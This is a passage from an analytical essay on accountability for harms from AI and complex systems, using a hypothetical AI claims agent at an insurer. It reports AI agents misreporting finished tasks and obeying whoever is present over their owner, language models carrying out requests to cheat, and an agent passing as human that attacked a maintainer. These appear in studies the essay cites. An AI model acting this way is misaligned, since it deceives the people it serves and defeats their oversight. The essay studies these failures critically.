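*A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* classes the Swiss cheese model as a chain-of-events model, in which one failure leads to the next, and warns that investigators' choice of model influences what they find. The engineer Nancy Leveson thinks chain-of-events models miss a growing class of accidents. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), she describes a chemical reactor in England whose computer controlled both the catalyst and the cooling water. The programmers had been told that if any fault occurred, the computer should leave every control as it was and sound an alarm. When a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox, the computer had just added catalyst and was only beginning to increase the cooling water, so it held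 the flow at a low rate. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the atmosphere.

An accident can happen even when no component fails and the software does what its specification requires. Testing each part separately would not reveal the danger. Leveson concludes that safety is an emergent property, which belongs to the whole system and not to any part. Engineers can measure a valve's reliability on a workbench, but whether the valve is safe depends on the plant around it.

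She therefore treats safety as a problem of control. Engineers first state constraints, such as a maximum pressure, and then work out who or what enforces each one. A controller, which may be a person or a program, acts on its picture of the current state of the process and corrects that picture with feedback. After an accident, investigators look for the constraint that nobody enforced and ask why. Perhaps no one had imposed it, or the controller had a false picture because the feedback never arrived. Controllers include managers and regulators as well as operators.

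For the insurer, the constraint might be that no patient loses covered treatment because of a wrong denial. The employee is responsible for enforcing it, but she cannot read a file in 48 seconds. If successful appeals also go to another department, she never learns which denials were wrong, and her picture of the agent's accuracy stays false however conscientious she is. Nine extra reviewers would fix the shortage of time, but without feedback all ten might keep trusting the agent too much.

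Leveson also doubts that accidents have a root cause. In 1995 an American Airlines pilot approaching Cali, Colombia, typed "R" into the flight computer instead of "ROZO". The computer selected a different radio beacon and turned the aircraft towards mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations, including the pilot's failure to check the new course, a mismatch between the charts and the computer, inadequate training and the lack of an international standard. Each fully explains how the pilot's request led to the wrong entry. Investigators looking for someone to blame tend to stop at the first suitable candidate. In the software-related aerospace accidents she studied, most reports went no further than assigning blame, usually to the operators. Since operators routinely depart from written procedures to get their work done, investigators can nearly always find a rule that somebody broke.

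### From safety to accountability

Reason and Leveson wrote about preventing accidents. To get from their work to a claim about accountability, one can argue as follows:

1. Serious harms usually arise from interactions among people, technology and procedures, not from one person's lapse.
2. Changing those arrangements prevents more harm than blaming individuals does.
3. People can specify the relevant properties and check them before any harm occurs.
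4. Without records and defined decision rights, nobody can be identified as responsible afterwards.
5. So accountability should start from the system.

Case studies of complex technology support the claim about interactions well, although investigators write most about accidents with complicated causes. The claim that changing the system prevents more harm is plausible but harder to establish. Reason relies on research into nuclear aircraft carriers, air traffic control centres and nuclear power plants that had few serious accidents despite dangerous work. Their staff constantly rehearse failures, and experts on the spot take control in an emergency. However, researchers chose these organisations because of their good records, so it is hard to tell whether the habits produced the records. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Leveson reports that scientific comparisons between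 her methods and older ones are only beginning.

Someone also has to want the change. The insurer saves money on wrong denials, so it may keep its single reviewer until a court or regulator makes that expensive. Sanctions on the people who control an arrangement are one way to change it. The evidence from safety science therefore counts against blaming the employee, but much less against penalising the insurer or the manager who set her quota.

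Engineers can check a system in advance without predicting every accident. *Beyond Normal Accidents* argues that they usually cannot foresee all the ways a complex system might fail, but can analyse its hazards and prevent whole classes of accident. For example, a rule that the claims agent may never send a denial by itself prevents many different errors. The timing of the checks also matters. Leveson warns that changing a finished design costs so much that the people checking it feel pressure to show that it is safe instead of looking for dangers. An inquiry found that this attitude contributed to the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. Tests of AI models can also be unreliable, which is a problem for duties that depend on the results.

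The Ariane 5 rocket illustrates the claim about records and decision rights. Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, recounts how its guidance software crashed 37 seconds after launch in 1996 because a number was too large for its storage format. The backup ran the same software and also crashed. The faulty routine served no purpose after lift-off. Programmers, designers, requirements engineers, testers and project managers could each have caught the problem, but each group attended to its own part of the project, and no individual was accountable for the loss.

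Kroll adds that the programme could have avoided this outcome by making named leaders answerable for failures across its departments. Yet the European Space Agency was plainly liable for the direct losses of about $370 million, whatever the state of its internal records. A forum that lacks records can often still identify an organisation, even if it cannot identify a person.

Cockburn (2026), who works at an engineering consultancy, makes the stronger claim in *Accountability Is A Design Property* that liability regimes function only when a system has clear decision rights, auditable evidence and points of control that still work under stress. He wants developers and deployers to draw up responsibility maps that match "the technical reality of who can change what". For the insurer, such a map would name who can change the quota, the agent's instructions and the model, which may each be controlled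 by a different company.

The maps are a good idea, but strict liability can function without them. Cockburn himself suggests that regulators presume against the operator or supplier when evidence is missing. A company with no logs would then be worse off than one with embarrassing logs, so companies would have a reason to keep logs. This rule concerns companies' duties, and it shows that human-centred principles can produce system properties as well as depend on them.

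### Proving that a decision followed the rules

Procedural regularity is one of the most precisely defined properties in this literature. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) uses the term for decisions made under announced rules that the decision-maker applies consistently. If an insurer makes decisions this way, a patient knows that nobody singled him out.

Publishing the software would not prove this. Code is hard to read even for experts, and in machine learning the code shows how the system learned, but the rule it applies comes from the data. A patient who could read all of the code would still not know whether the insurer had used the published version on his claim. Kroll and colleagues also point out that no amount of testing can establish every property of a finished program. To be certain of a property, engineers have to design the program to guarantee it,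 so accountability has to be part of the design from the start.

One proposal uses tools from cryptography. With a cryptographic commitment, a health insurer runs its rules through a mathematical function and publishes the short result. The rules cannot be worked out from the result, but the insurer cannot later pass off different rules as the original ones. A zero-knowledge proof can then show a regulator that the denial of a claim followed from the committed rules and the patient's file without disclosing either, which protects the insurer's trade secrets and the patient's medical privacy.

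Randomness needs separate treatment. Kroll and colleagues discuss the lottery that the US State Department uses to award some visas. Kroll explains elsewhere that an operator can run a correct lottery program millions of times and keep the run in which a favoured person wins. A claims agent built on a language model raises the same concern because such models often give different answers to the same input. The insurer could rerun the agent on an expensive claim until it recommended a denial, then file a truthful log of the last run. To prevent this, the insurer would have to commit in advance to the source of randomness and to a single run per claim.

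### Traceability, identity and permissions

Traceability is less demanding than cryptographic proof and much more common in regulation. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires automatic logging for high-risk systems. For computer security, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks more specifically for the ability to trace an action "to the entity on whose behalf the action is being taken", as quoted in *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026).

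The choice of what to record can determine who gets the blame. If the insurer's log holds only the agent's recommendation, the time and the name of the employee who approved it, every investigation of a wrong denial will lead to her. If the log also shows how many claims she had that day, who set that number and which version of the agent's instructions was in force, the investigation can reach her manager and the developer. Kroll therefore advises designers to work out what an overseeing body will need to ask, and only then decide what to store.

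AI agents make it harder to establish on whose behalf an action took place. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave agents email accounts, file storage and long-term memory in a laboratory, and had twenty researchers interact with them for two weeks. The people around an agent tended to assume that its owner was responsible for it, but the agents did not reliably behave as though they answered to that owner. They responded to competing cues from whoever was present. Shapira and colleagues conclude that current agents lack three foundations of accountability:

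- a grounded model of the stakeholders, meaning a dependable grasp of whose instructions count and whose interests are at stake;
- verifiable identity, so that others can establish who or what they are dealing with;
- reliable authentication, so that a person who claims to be the owner has to prove it.

In several cases an agent also reported that it had completed a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise. A claims agent's summary of its own work is therefore a poor substitute for a log that separate software writes. The study was exploratory and used a small number of agents, which researchers were trying to make fail, so it shows that these failures can happen but not how often. Shapira and colleagues decline to say whether the owner, the user who triggered an action or the deploying organisation should be responsible. With better authentication, a court could establish who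 gave an instruction, but it would still have to decide whether that person should be responsible for the result.

Proposed remedies include identifiers that link each agent to a human principal, logs of actions, human approval for high-stakes decisions and a way to shut an agent down in the middle of a task. Another is to scope an agent's permissions by limiting the data and tools it can use. An insurer, for example, could let its agent read files but not alter them, and recommend denials but not send them. Scoped permissions prevent some harms outright. Because somebody granted each permission, a forum can also ask that person why they granted it.

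### An experiment on delegation and honesty

The design of a system can also influence whether the people using it behave well. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in 13 experiments, reported in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). In the first main study, 597 people in the United States watched ten rolls of a die on a screen. They earned one cent for reporting a 1, two cents for a 2 and so on, so they could make money by lying. The researchers randomly assigned them to report the rolls themselves or to delegate the reports to a simple machine in one of three ways.

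| Who reported | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| A machine following rules | Specified what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A machine trained on examples | Chose one of three sets of example reports | About 50% |
| A machine pursuing a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

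In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and those who delegated produced almost the same percentages. Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by suggesting that people find it morally uncomfortable to see themselves as liars. Turning a dial towards profit lets them leave the details to the machine, so they don't have to spell out the lie as they would when writing a rule to report a 6 for every 1.

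The 15% figure needs some care because the dial had seven settings and only full accuracy counted as honest, so people who picked at random would have looked honest about 14% of the time. Köbis and colleagues found that the result held after they relabelled the dial, and that their main findings held when they measured the reported numbers directly. This makes confusion a less likely explanation, but some participants may have settled for the middle of the dial. The 20-point drop between reporting in person and writing explicit rules is harder to explain away, and the researchers had not expected it.

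In later studies, participants gave instructions in ordinary language. About a quarter of their instructions for the die-roll task asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those for a machine and those for another person. Across the die-roll task and a tax-reporting task, human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models complied far more often, carrying out roughly 60% of such requests in the tax task and 95% in the die-roll task.

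The models, among them GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old, so the rates may not hold for current ones. In the die-roll task, most of the models kept cheating after being reminded that dishonesty violates principles of fairness and integrity. The safeguard that worked best was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions. Mittelstadt's complaint that high-level principles give people too little guidance seems to have applied to these models too.

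Participants were given the dial at random, so differences in character cannot explain why so many more people cheated with it. A forum that judged only the cheats would overlook both the interface's effect and the person who designed it. It would still have no reason to excuse the cheats, since every participant could have chosen full accuracy. An insurer that tells its agent to reduce the cost of claims is doing something similar to turning the dial, and should have to explain why it did not tell the agent to refuse only what the policy excludes. The stakes in the die-roll task were at most 60 cents, and no one asked participants to justify their reports, so the experiments do not show how far a real forum would have restrained them.

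### Whether properties can replace principles

Lechterman's point that the standard for accountability must come from outside it also applies to system properties. Kroll and colleagues accept this for procedural regularity, which ensures that a decision-maker follows its rules but not that the rules are good policy. An insurer that refused every claim above $10,000 could follow its rules perfectly, keep complete logs and give its AI agent only narrow permissions.

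Safety engineers rarely face disagreement about goals, because everyone agrees that a reactor should not overheat. People do disagree about how many wrongly denied insurance claims are acceptable. Denying fewer claims would mean fewer injured patients but also more payments for treatment that the policy does not cover, partly at other customers' cost. Engineers can measure both kinds of error, but they cannot determine from those measurements how to trade one against the other.

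Kroll has a reasonable reply, similar to Lechterman's case for starting before people agree on norms. People who disagree about what is fair may still agree on a body to review individual cases and on the records it will need, and designers can build the system to keep those records. This is a good argument for starting work on system properties early, but principles are still needed to decide who sits on the body, who may bring a complaint and what the body can order. Kroll also agrees with the human-centred side that people and corporations must be the ones held accountable.

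### Seeing a system without being able to change it

Much of what advocates of system properties ask for is information, which may reach people who can do nothing with it. Ananny and Crawford argue in *Seeing without knowing* that people sometimes equate being able to see a system with being able to know how it works and govern it. They set out ten limitations of transparency as an ideal. Kemper and Kolkman (2019) make a related point in the subtitle of *Transparent to whom?*, which says there is no algorithmic accountability without a critical audience.

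In the insurance case, neither the patient nor the employee is able to both find an error and correct it. Even with the agent's complete log, the patient might not understand it. An expert might help him find the error, but he still could not make the insurer pay for his treatment. The employee has the authority to reject a recommendation but lacks the time to find out which ones are wrong. Kroll concedes that records do little for accountability if people ignore them or fail to act on them.

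Defenders of system properties can answer that people can also design the power to act. Cockburn proposes specialised bodies for AI harms, similar to employment tribunals, with technical expertise, powers to demand disclosure and deadlines short enough to matter. They could order a company to correct or stop what it is doing, as well as pay damages. The proposal would help the patient a great deal, but it makes a tribunal part of the system, and a tribunal depends on legal duties that people owe each other. Written requirements are not enough either. Cockburn reports that England's health service has safety standards that divide accountability between the parties, yet recent research found that only 25.6% of the digital technologies deployed in its organisations were fully assured.

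### The system from nowhere

Talk about systems can also hide the people who designed them, much as the word "autonomous" does. *The System From Nowhere*, a 2026 essay from Cybernetic Forests, discusses headlines reporting that OpenAI's models "went rogue" and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. It objects that OpenAI had removed the model's cybersecurity blocks and chosen to test it on a machine with a live network connection.

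The essay goes too far when it treats such incidents as little more than incompetence and public relations. Engineers can know that a machine has a network connection and still not foresee what a capable model will do with it. The essay's point about accountability still holds, because a company that removes a safeguard should have to explain why, whether or not it foresaw the result.

A follower of Leveson could accept nearly all of this. Leveson asks investigators to look beyond the events and the immediate conditions behind them to a third level, which includes production pressure, overconfidence and poor management of change. Cybernetic Forests likewise puts more blame on an industry that prizes speed than on any single engineer, and recommends widening the boundary of the system to include the people who build and deploy the model. The objection therefore applies mainly to people who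 use "system" to mean only the software.

Widening the boundary also creates a problem. Before the chemical disaster at Bhopal, India, in 1984, the plant's owners cut staff, postponed maintenance and eliminated refrigeration. Leveson says the plant drifted towards disaster through a series of such decisions, and that if one mistake had not set off the accident, another would have. This is a convincing explanation but an incomplete finding of accountability, because when hundreds of decisions contributed, an inquiry can blame the culture and name nobody. A forum needs some rule for choosing among the contributors. Human-centred principles offer the rule that those who had the authority to change a dangerous condition, and reason to know about it, should answer for leaving it in place.

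### Learning from errors and punishing recklessness

Reason does not think the person approach and the system approach force a choice between punishing people and learning from them. Workers will report mistakes only if they trust the organisation, and he argues that this trust requires a just culture, in which people share an understanding of the line between blameless and blameworthy acts. He grants that some unsafe acts are egregious and says that the operators at Chernobyl were wrong to switch off successive safety systems.

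A just culture would treat the insurance employee differently depending on her circumstances. If she approved a wrong denial after the 48 seconds her job allowed, disciplining her would not improve her work. If she had eight minutes per claim and approved whole batches without opening them, she was reckless. A log of when she opened each file would help distinguish the two cases, so the records that advocates of system properties want can protect a careful worker as well as expose a careless one. Under the same approach, the manager can also be blameworthy, for example if he read reports of wrong denials for months and left the quota unchanged.

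Some conflict remains, because the injured patient may want to use the employee's error reports in court, and the employee may stop writing them if they can be used that way. One solution is to keep voluntary reports out of court but let the court see automatic logs. This is easier with an AI agent than with a surgeon, since the agent's actions can be logged even if nobody reports an error. But the logs will not contain everything the employee knows, such as that her colleagues have stopped reading the files, so the insurer still needs her to speak freely.

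The patient and the insurer's other customers also need different things from a forum. Cranefield and Oren draw on social accountability research that distinguishes four remedies: correcting the error, compensating the victim, sanctioning those responsible and guaranteeing that the failure will not recur. A court could order the insurer to compensate the patient and a regulator could require more reviewers, and neither would have to find that the employee did anything wrong.

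## Whether autonomous systems leave no one responsible

Even if a court orders the insurer to pay, the injured patient may want to know who was responsible for the denial. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that for some harms caused by learning machines, nobody is responsible. If he is right, a forum that insists on finding a responsible person will sometimes treat someone unjustly.

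### The argument from control

According to Matthias, responsibility for ordinary machines depends on control. The manufacturer tells the operator what the machine will do, and an operator who uses it accordingly accepts responsibility for the results. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody who lights a candle expects an explosion.

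A machine that keeps learning after its sale does not fit this division. Matthias imagines office lifts that adapt to the building's traffic. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can point out that the lifts have changed their own settings since installation, and nobody in the building told them to ignore the 34th floor. The lifts learn by trial and error, so they will occasionally make errors, and a better programmer could not have prevented this.

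The argument runs as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. Some machines behave in ways that neither their makers nor their operators can predict or control.
3. The machines are not responsible either.
4. So when such behaviour causes harm, no one is responsible.

Matthias says little about whether the machine itself could be responsible. Sparrow (2007) considers this in *Killer Robots*, which applies the argument to an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers. He argues that its programmers could not control the choice, its commander did not make it, and nobody can punish a machine that cannot suffer. He concludes that armies should not use such weapons, because a just war requires that someone be responsible for each death.

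Matthias wanted to keep using machines that learn. He thought that tasks like traffic control and medical diagnosis had become too complex for simpler machines, and that morality and law would have to adapt.

Many of today's agents fit Matthias's argument less well than the lifts do. A claims agent without a memory, for example, does not learn from each claim. But the second premise requires only that people cannot predict or control what the machine does. As he pointed out, nobody can read a neural network's rules off its parameters, and its makers have to infer its behaviour from tests.

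### Four gaps in the insurance case

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that there are at least four responsibility gaps, with different causes, and that Matthias described only one of them.

He described the culpability gap, in which something goes wrong and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. In the insurance case, the developer might say that it disclosed the error rate, the manager that competitors also use one reviewer, and the employee that she had 48 seconds for each review. The employee could hardly have done better, but the manager could have worked out how little time she had by dividing eight hours by 600. The case has a culpability gap only if the manager's excuse is legitimate too.

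A moral accountability gap arises when people can no longer explain their actions to one another, whether or not anyone wants to blame them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who relies on an AI system for a diagnosis and cannot tell the patient the reasons for it. If the insurance patient calls the employee to ask why she refused his treatment, she may know only that the agent recommended refusal.

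Public accountability is the duty of public officials to explain their actions to a public forum, so a private insurer may not owe it. But if the insurer processes claims for a state health programme, programmers and data analysts, often at private companies, now exercise discretion that once belonged to case workers, and the public rarely sees their work. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's 2018 book *Automating Inequality*, which describes contractors who could not or would not explain failures in the software that some US states used to allocate welfare benefits.

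The active responsibility gap arises before anyone is harmed. Some people who build or use AI do not realise that preventing harm is part of their job, and others know it is but lack the training or motivation to act. The developer's engineers may think their duty ends once the system scores well on a test. The insurer's manager may know that wrong denials injure people and still keep a single reviewer because his superiors want lower costs.

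Opaque software is only one cause of these gaps. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point to trade secrecy, outsourcing and confusion among engineers about their social role, and note that bureaucracies produced culpability gaps long before machine learning. They criticise "solutionism", the belief that a new technical or legal tool can close the gaps by itself. For example, an agent that explained every recommendation clearly would help the employee answer the patient, but it would not give her time to read the explanations. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would rather design the whole sociotechnical system for meaningful human control.

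### Foreseeing a kind of harm

Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, distinguishes people who doubt that responsibility gaps exist, people who accept them without much concern, and people who think we should be concerned. One detailed argument for doubting them depends on what exactly a responsible person has to control.

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, considers a drone whose commander orders it to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. It mistakes surrendering soldiers for a legitimate target and bombs them. Himmelreich accepts that responsibility requires control and sets a demanding test for it. A commander controls whether an outcome occurs if there is an order she can give such that:

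- if she gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations;
- if she did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

By this test she does not control whether the drone bombs these soldiers, since in slightly different circumstances it would have bombed someone else or nobody. But she does control whether a drone that might bomb the wrong people is flying over the region. Himmelreich calls this a probabilistic outcome and thinks controlling it is enough to make her answerable for the risk.

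Himmelreich compares the commander with a killer who starts a machine that kills one of two victims at random. The killer does not control which of them dies, but nobody would excuse him on that ground. Because the killer means harm and the commander does not, Himmelreich adds a second case, in which the commander of a mountain rescue service sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing that the attempt is risky. The climber and one ranger die. The rescue commander meant well and may have decided correctly, but still has to explain why the risk was worth taking.

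In the insurance case, someone controlled whether the agent would process claims at all, even though nobody controlled whether it would wrongly deny this particular patient. Matthias anticipated this kind of reply. He wrote in a note that a statistic, such as 97% of lifts performing close to their optimum, does not guarantee against error and so does not settle who is responsible. That may be fair for a single lift ride, but if each of 600 daily denials has an independent one-in-twenty chance of being wrong, the chance of a day without a wrong denial is less than one in a trillion.

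Himmelreich claims only that the commander must answer for the risk. Whether she also deserves blame depends on what evidence she had and whether she was negligent or reckless. He leaves open how improbable an outcome can be and still count as part of the risk she took. This is a serious omission, because he defends foreseeability partly by saying that anyone can foresee that mistakes might happen. By that standard every harm is foreseeable, including a crash after a father lends his daughter the car.

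A forum needs a narrower description, such as "the agent wrongly refuses about one in twenty claims of this kind", and someone has to test the agent to get it. Himmelreich expects armed forces to test their weapons and tell commanders how often they malfunction. His defence of human responsibility is therefore most convincing when someone has measured the relevant system property, or has deployed the system without measuring it when they should have.

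### The choice to use an unpredictable system

Even Sparrow accepts that deploying a weapon can be enough to make someone responsible for what it does. He writes that if a weapon's autonomy meant only that people could not always predict its behaviour, using it would be like firing long-range artillery, where the officer who decides to fire is responsible for shells that land off target. He thinks the officer escapes responsibility only when the weapon really chooses its own targets, in a sense he admits is "somewhat mysterious". Matthias also accepts that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling risky lifts without a proper warning, though he adds that there may have been no safer system to sell.

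How well people can justify using an autonomous system depends on what else they could have done. Matthias describes software that looks for lung cancer in biopsies where no experienced pathologist is available. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer and accepted more false alarms in return. He points out that requiring an expert to check every result would defeat the purpose, since a clinic with an expert would not need the software. A clinic that uses the software has made a choice, but it can justify that choice to a patient who received a false alarm. The insurer has a weaker justification because it could have hired more reviewers.

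Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, rejects the assumption that technology creates a responsibility gap and describes moral responsibility as a dynamic and flexible process. This seems right about accountability, where a forum can start with whoever is nearest and move on as it learns more, just as the patient could turn from the employee to her manager. But the process has to start with someone and needs information to continue, so it works better when a system keeps records and identifies its operator.

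Criminal law is less flexible, because many crimes require a guilty mind. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, imagines an agent that receives a lawful goal, commits a crime in pursuing it and hires people through an online labour platform for the physical work. The user asked for nothing illegal, the workers may not know their tasks form part of a crime, and the law does not recognise the agent as having a mind. Krook proposes making users and workers liable if they acted with intent or recklessness, and even without fault where a risk is common knowledge. These are proposals for reform, so the gap he describes may be harder to dismiss under existing law than the moral gap.

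### Answering without fault

Even if every excuse in the insurance case is valid, someone could still take responsibility voluntarily. The insurer's chief executive might announce, before the agent handles its first claim, that she will answer for whatever it does. The patient would then have someone to question, but this would depend on the goodwill of a person with a great deal to lose. A company could also give the role to someone with no power to change anything.

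Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that people can owe an answer for a harm even if they neither volunteer to give one nor are at fault. In his view, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. He takes an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a careful lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. Everyone who drives has an obligation to guard against accidents, so the driver owes the child's parents an answer. He may only be able to say that he did his best and that the failure was beyond his control.

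Kiener bases this on an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason does not disappear when we fail to act on it. A parent who did not take the children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. The driver had a reason to avoid hitting the child and, having failed, should do the next best thing. If he told the parents that their loss was bad luck and had nothing to do with him, he would disrespect them.

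Kiener concedes that his argument is not conclusive, and some philosophers deny that a blameless driver is answerable. Van de Poel and Sand base answerability on a reasonable suspicion that the person had control. Kiener goes further, claiming that the driver owes an answer even to parents who already know he was not at fault.

Kiener considers many people who might be responsible in place of the driver when the lorry drives itself, including software engineers, testers, compliance officers and users. He concludes that AI creates an abundance of responsibility, and that the difficulty is how to deal with it. The injured patient could demand answers from the developer's engineers, the insurer's managers and the employee. If they all truthfully say they did their best, their answers will not have corrected anything.

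On Kiener's view, the patient therefore has people to question, but the forum still faces the problem of many hands. His view relies less on system properties than Himmelreich's, because people can answer without explaining how the software reached its output, and those who use an opaque agent cannot cite its opacity as an excuse for silence. The forum must still connect the harm to each person's contribution, which is difficult without records.

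### Whether a missing culprit matters

Other philosophers accept that sometimes nobody is to blame but doubt that this is a problem. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026), which proves a limit on accountability within a mathematical model, attributes such a view to Königs. According to the paper, he thinks existing institutions can handle any remaining uncertainty.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss and criticise a comparison with bridges that makes the view more plausible. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts this. People could likewise set a tolerance level for AI failures, as low as technology allows, and stop looking for a culprit when a system that meets it fails. Whether anyone was at fault would then depend partly on a measured property of the system.

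Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that the comparison assumes a settled standard of reasonable care for building or using AI, when people are still working out what that standard is. They add that if harms regularly leave no one to blame, people have less reason to prevent them, victims are less likely to receive compensation, and an angry public may look for a scapegoat.

Some of these losses are easier to repair than others. Strict liability could compensate the patient without blaming anyone, and the cost would give the insurer a reason to improve, but the patient might still lack an explanation. How often the gap occurs also matters. Sparrow accepts that nobody is responsible for some isolated accidents in war, but objects to weapons for which this is typically the case. Similarly, an insurer could perhaps attribute one freak denial to bad luck, but not thirty a day.

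In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) argues that responsibility gaps can be welcome in tragic choices, where moral considerations conflict and no option satisfies them all. A doctor with two patients and one intensive-care bed faces such a choice and may feel guilty for years. Leaving the decision to a machine could relieve her of some of that burden.

The case for welcoming a gap seems to hold only if the machine decides at least as well as the doctor would. Someone would also have to answer for giving it the decision. The argument does not help the insurer, because the policy covered the patient's treatment and no competing claim justified refusing it. But insurers would have an obvious interest in describing their denials as tragic choices between patients.

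### Accountability that no effort can achieve

Nguyen and colleagues take the possibility of a responsibility gap seriously but do not attribute it to the machine alone. In their 2026 study of what they call constitutive AI unaccountability, they examine the conditions under which nobody can be accountable, however hard people try.

Nguyen and colleagues compare being accountable to being a company director. Expertise alone does not make someone a director, because the position exists only under rules that establish it. Similarly, if nobody in an arrangement qualifies as an accountable actor, further audits will not create one, which is why they locate the problem in the arrangement as a whole. The same software might have an accountable operator if a registered company ran it under its own name.

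They developed their framework from published papers and interviews. A database search returned 472 publications, and after screening and following up citations they selected 15 papers for close analysis. They then reanalysed 27 interviews with AI professionals from technical, legal and sociotechnical backgrounds, which they had conducted for a broader project. From this material they derived 20 conditions in nine categories and wrote a diagnostic question for each. One is whether a specific person in the organisation is accountable for bad outcomes.

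Finally, they applied the questions to OpenClaw, using the project's documentation, the maintainer's account of the attack on him and an independent security analysis. The table lists the nine categories with some of the findings.

| Category | What it covers | The OpenClaw case |
|---|---|---|
| Actor network dynamics | Many people and companies share the work, or powerful ones escape the rules | Hundreds of contributors and a licence that disclaims liability |
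| Sanction incapacity | Nobody can sue or punish the actor | The agent is only software |
| Regulatory gap | Rules are unclear, or practitioners do not know them | Uncertainty about how the EU's AI Act applies |
| Systemic ambiguity | Nobody can explain or trace what the system did | An unregistered agent that can edit its own instructions |
| Moral incapacity | The actor cannot understand or learn from consequences | The agent apologised, then went on submitting code elsewhere |
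| Temporal rationalisation | Oversight is too slow or decays over time | The attack appeared before anyone could intervene |
| Accountability displacement | Responsibility shifts to someone or something else | The agent passed as a human being |
| Ideological rationalisation | People present AI as beyond human control | Not detected |
| Economic-driven prioritisation | Profit or speed comes before accountability | Not detected |

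Nguyen and colleagues detected 17 of the 20 conditions. The three they did not detect were the two in the last rows and automation bias, in which people defer to a machine instead of judging for themselves.

The agent had a human identity on the code-sharing site GitHub, a blog and the social network X. This identity came from OpenClaw's default settings, which include the line "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." In practice, the open-source community became the forum, and it was easily misled. The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mainly in discussions that linked to the agent's blog rather than to his own account.

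Nguyen and colleagues regard some of the 20 conditions as harder to resolve than others. A company can often settle confusion about who is in charge by allocating responsibility clearly. Liability rules and commercial incentives can also be changed, but those who benefit from the present ones resist. No reform can make today's machines feel remorse, so people can only assign liability to humans regardless of fault or restrict where they use such systems. Nguyen and colleagues place Nissenbaum's four barriers among the problems that people can resolve.

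This makes the claim of impossibility weaker than it sounds. By definition, an arrangement with no eligible actor cannot produce accountability. The practical questions are how often such arrangements occur and how hard they are to change, which the study was not designed to answer. Nguyen and colleagues caution that their counts of coded passages do not measure how common a condition is. They also acknowledge that they applied their questions to only one system, which they describe as the most autonomous AI agent publicly documented, so the high score may partly reflect their choice of case.

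The score of 17 is also hard to interpret because some questions have the same answer for every current AI system. One is whether the system has the characteristics of a natural person capable of bearing accountability. A spam filter does not, but that makes the company running it no harder to sue. The claims agent would not either, yet the patient can sue an insurer with an address and assets. It may even have been possible to hold OpenClaw's operator accountable, since Nguyen and colleagues say only that the operator remained unidentifiable for over a week. If someone could identify the operator after that, accountability was delayed but still possible.

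The questions are more useful as a checklist than as a score. In the insurance case, they would draw attention to the savings from wrong denials and to work that moves too fast for human oversight. Another question is whether the person formally responsible actually has the authority to intervene, which the employee has mainly on paper.

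## Whether a human overseer can carry the responsibility

The employee has this authority because the insurer placed her between the agent and the patient. The most common way to apply human-centred principles is to name a person to watch an AI system or approve what it does, which is often called keeping a human in the loop. A forum then has someone to question, and the organisation can truthfully say that a machine does not have the last word. But an overseer can fairly carry responsibility only if she can notice and stop errors, which depends on how other people designed the system and her job.

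### Meaningful human control

The term "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons. Many participants agreed that people should keep some control over such weapons, but they disagreed about what would make it meaningful. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two necessary conditions. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, restate them for engineers, applying both to the AI system together with the people who work with it:

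- **Tracking.** The system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances.
- **Tracing.** At least one person who designs or interacts with the system has a proper moral and technical understanding of what it does, what it can do and how it may affect the world.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues use a thermometer to explain tracking. The mercury rises with the temperature and stays still when only the humidity changes, so it tracks temperature and not humidity. An engineer could test the claims agent similarly, by giving it pairs of files that differ in one respect. If the agent changes its recommendation when only coverage of the treatment differs, it tracks coverage. If it refuses the more expensive treatment when only the price differs, it tracks the insurer's costs.

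Tracking is therefore partly a system property, which an engineer can measure before the agent handles its first claim. But the measurement does not show which reasons the agent ought to track, and deciding that requires principles. An agent that refused expensive treatments would closely track the reasons of a manager who wanted to save money. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* reports a reply from the philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp, who argues that the system must track considerations that actually count for or against an action, not just whatever motivates the person in charge.

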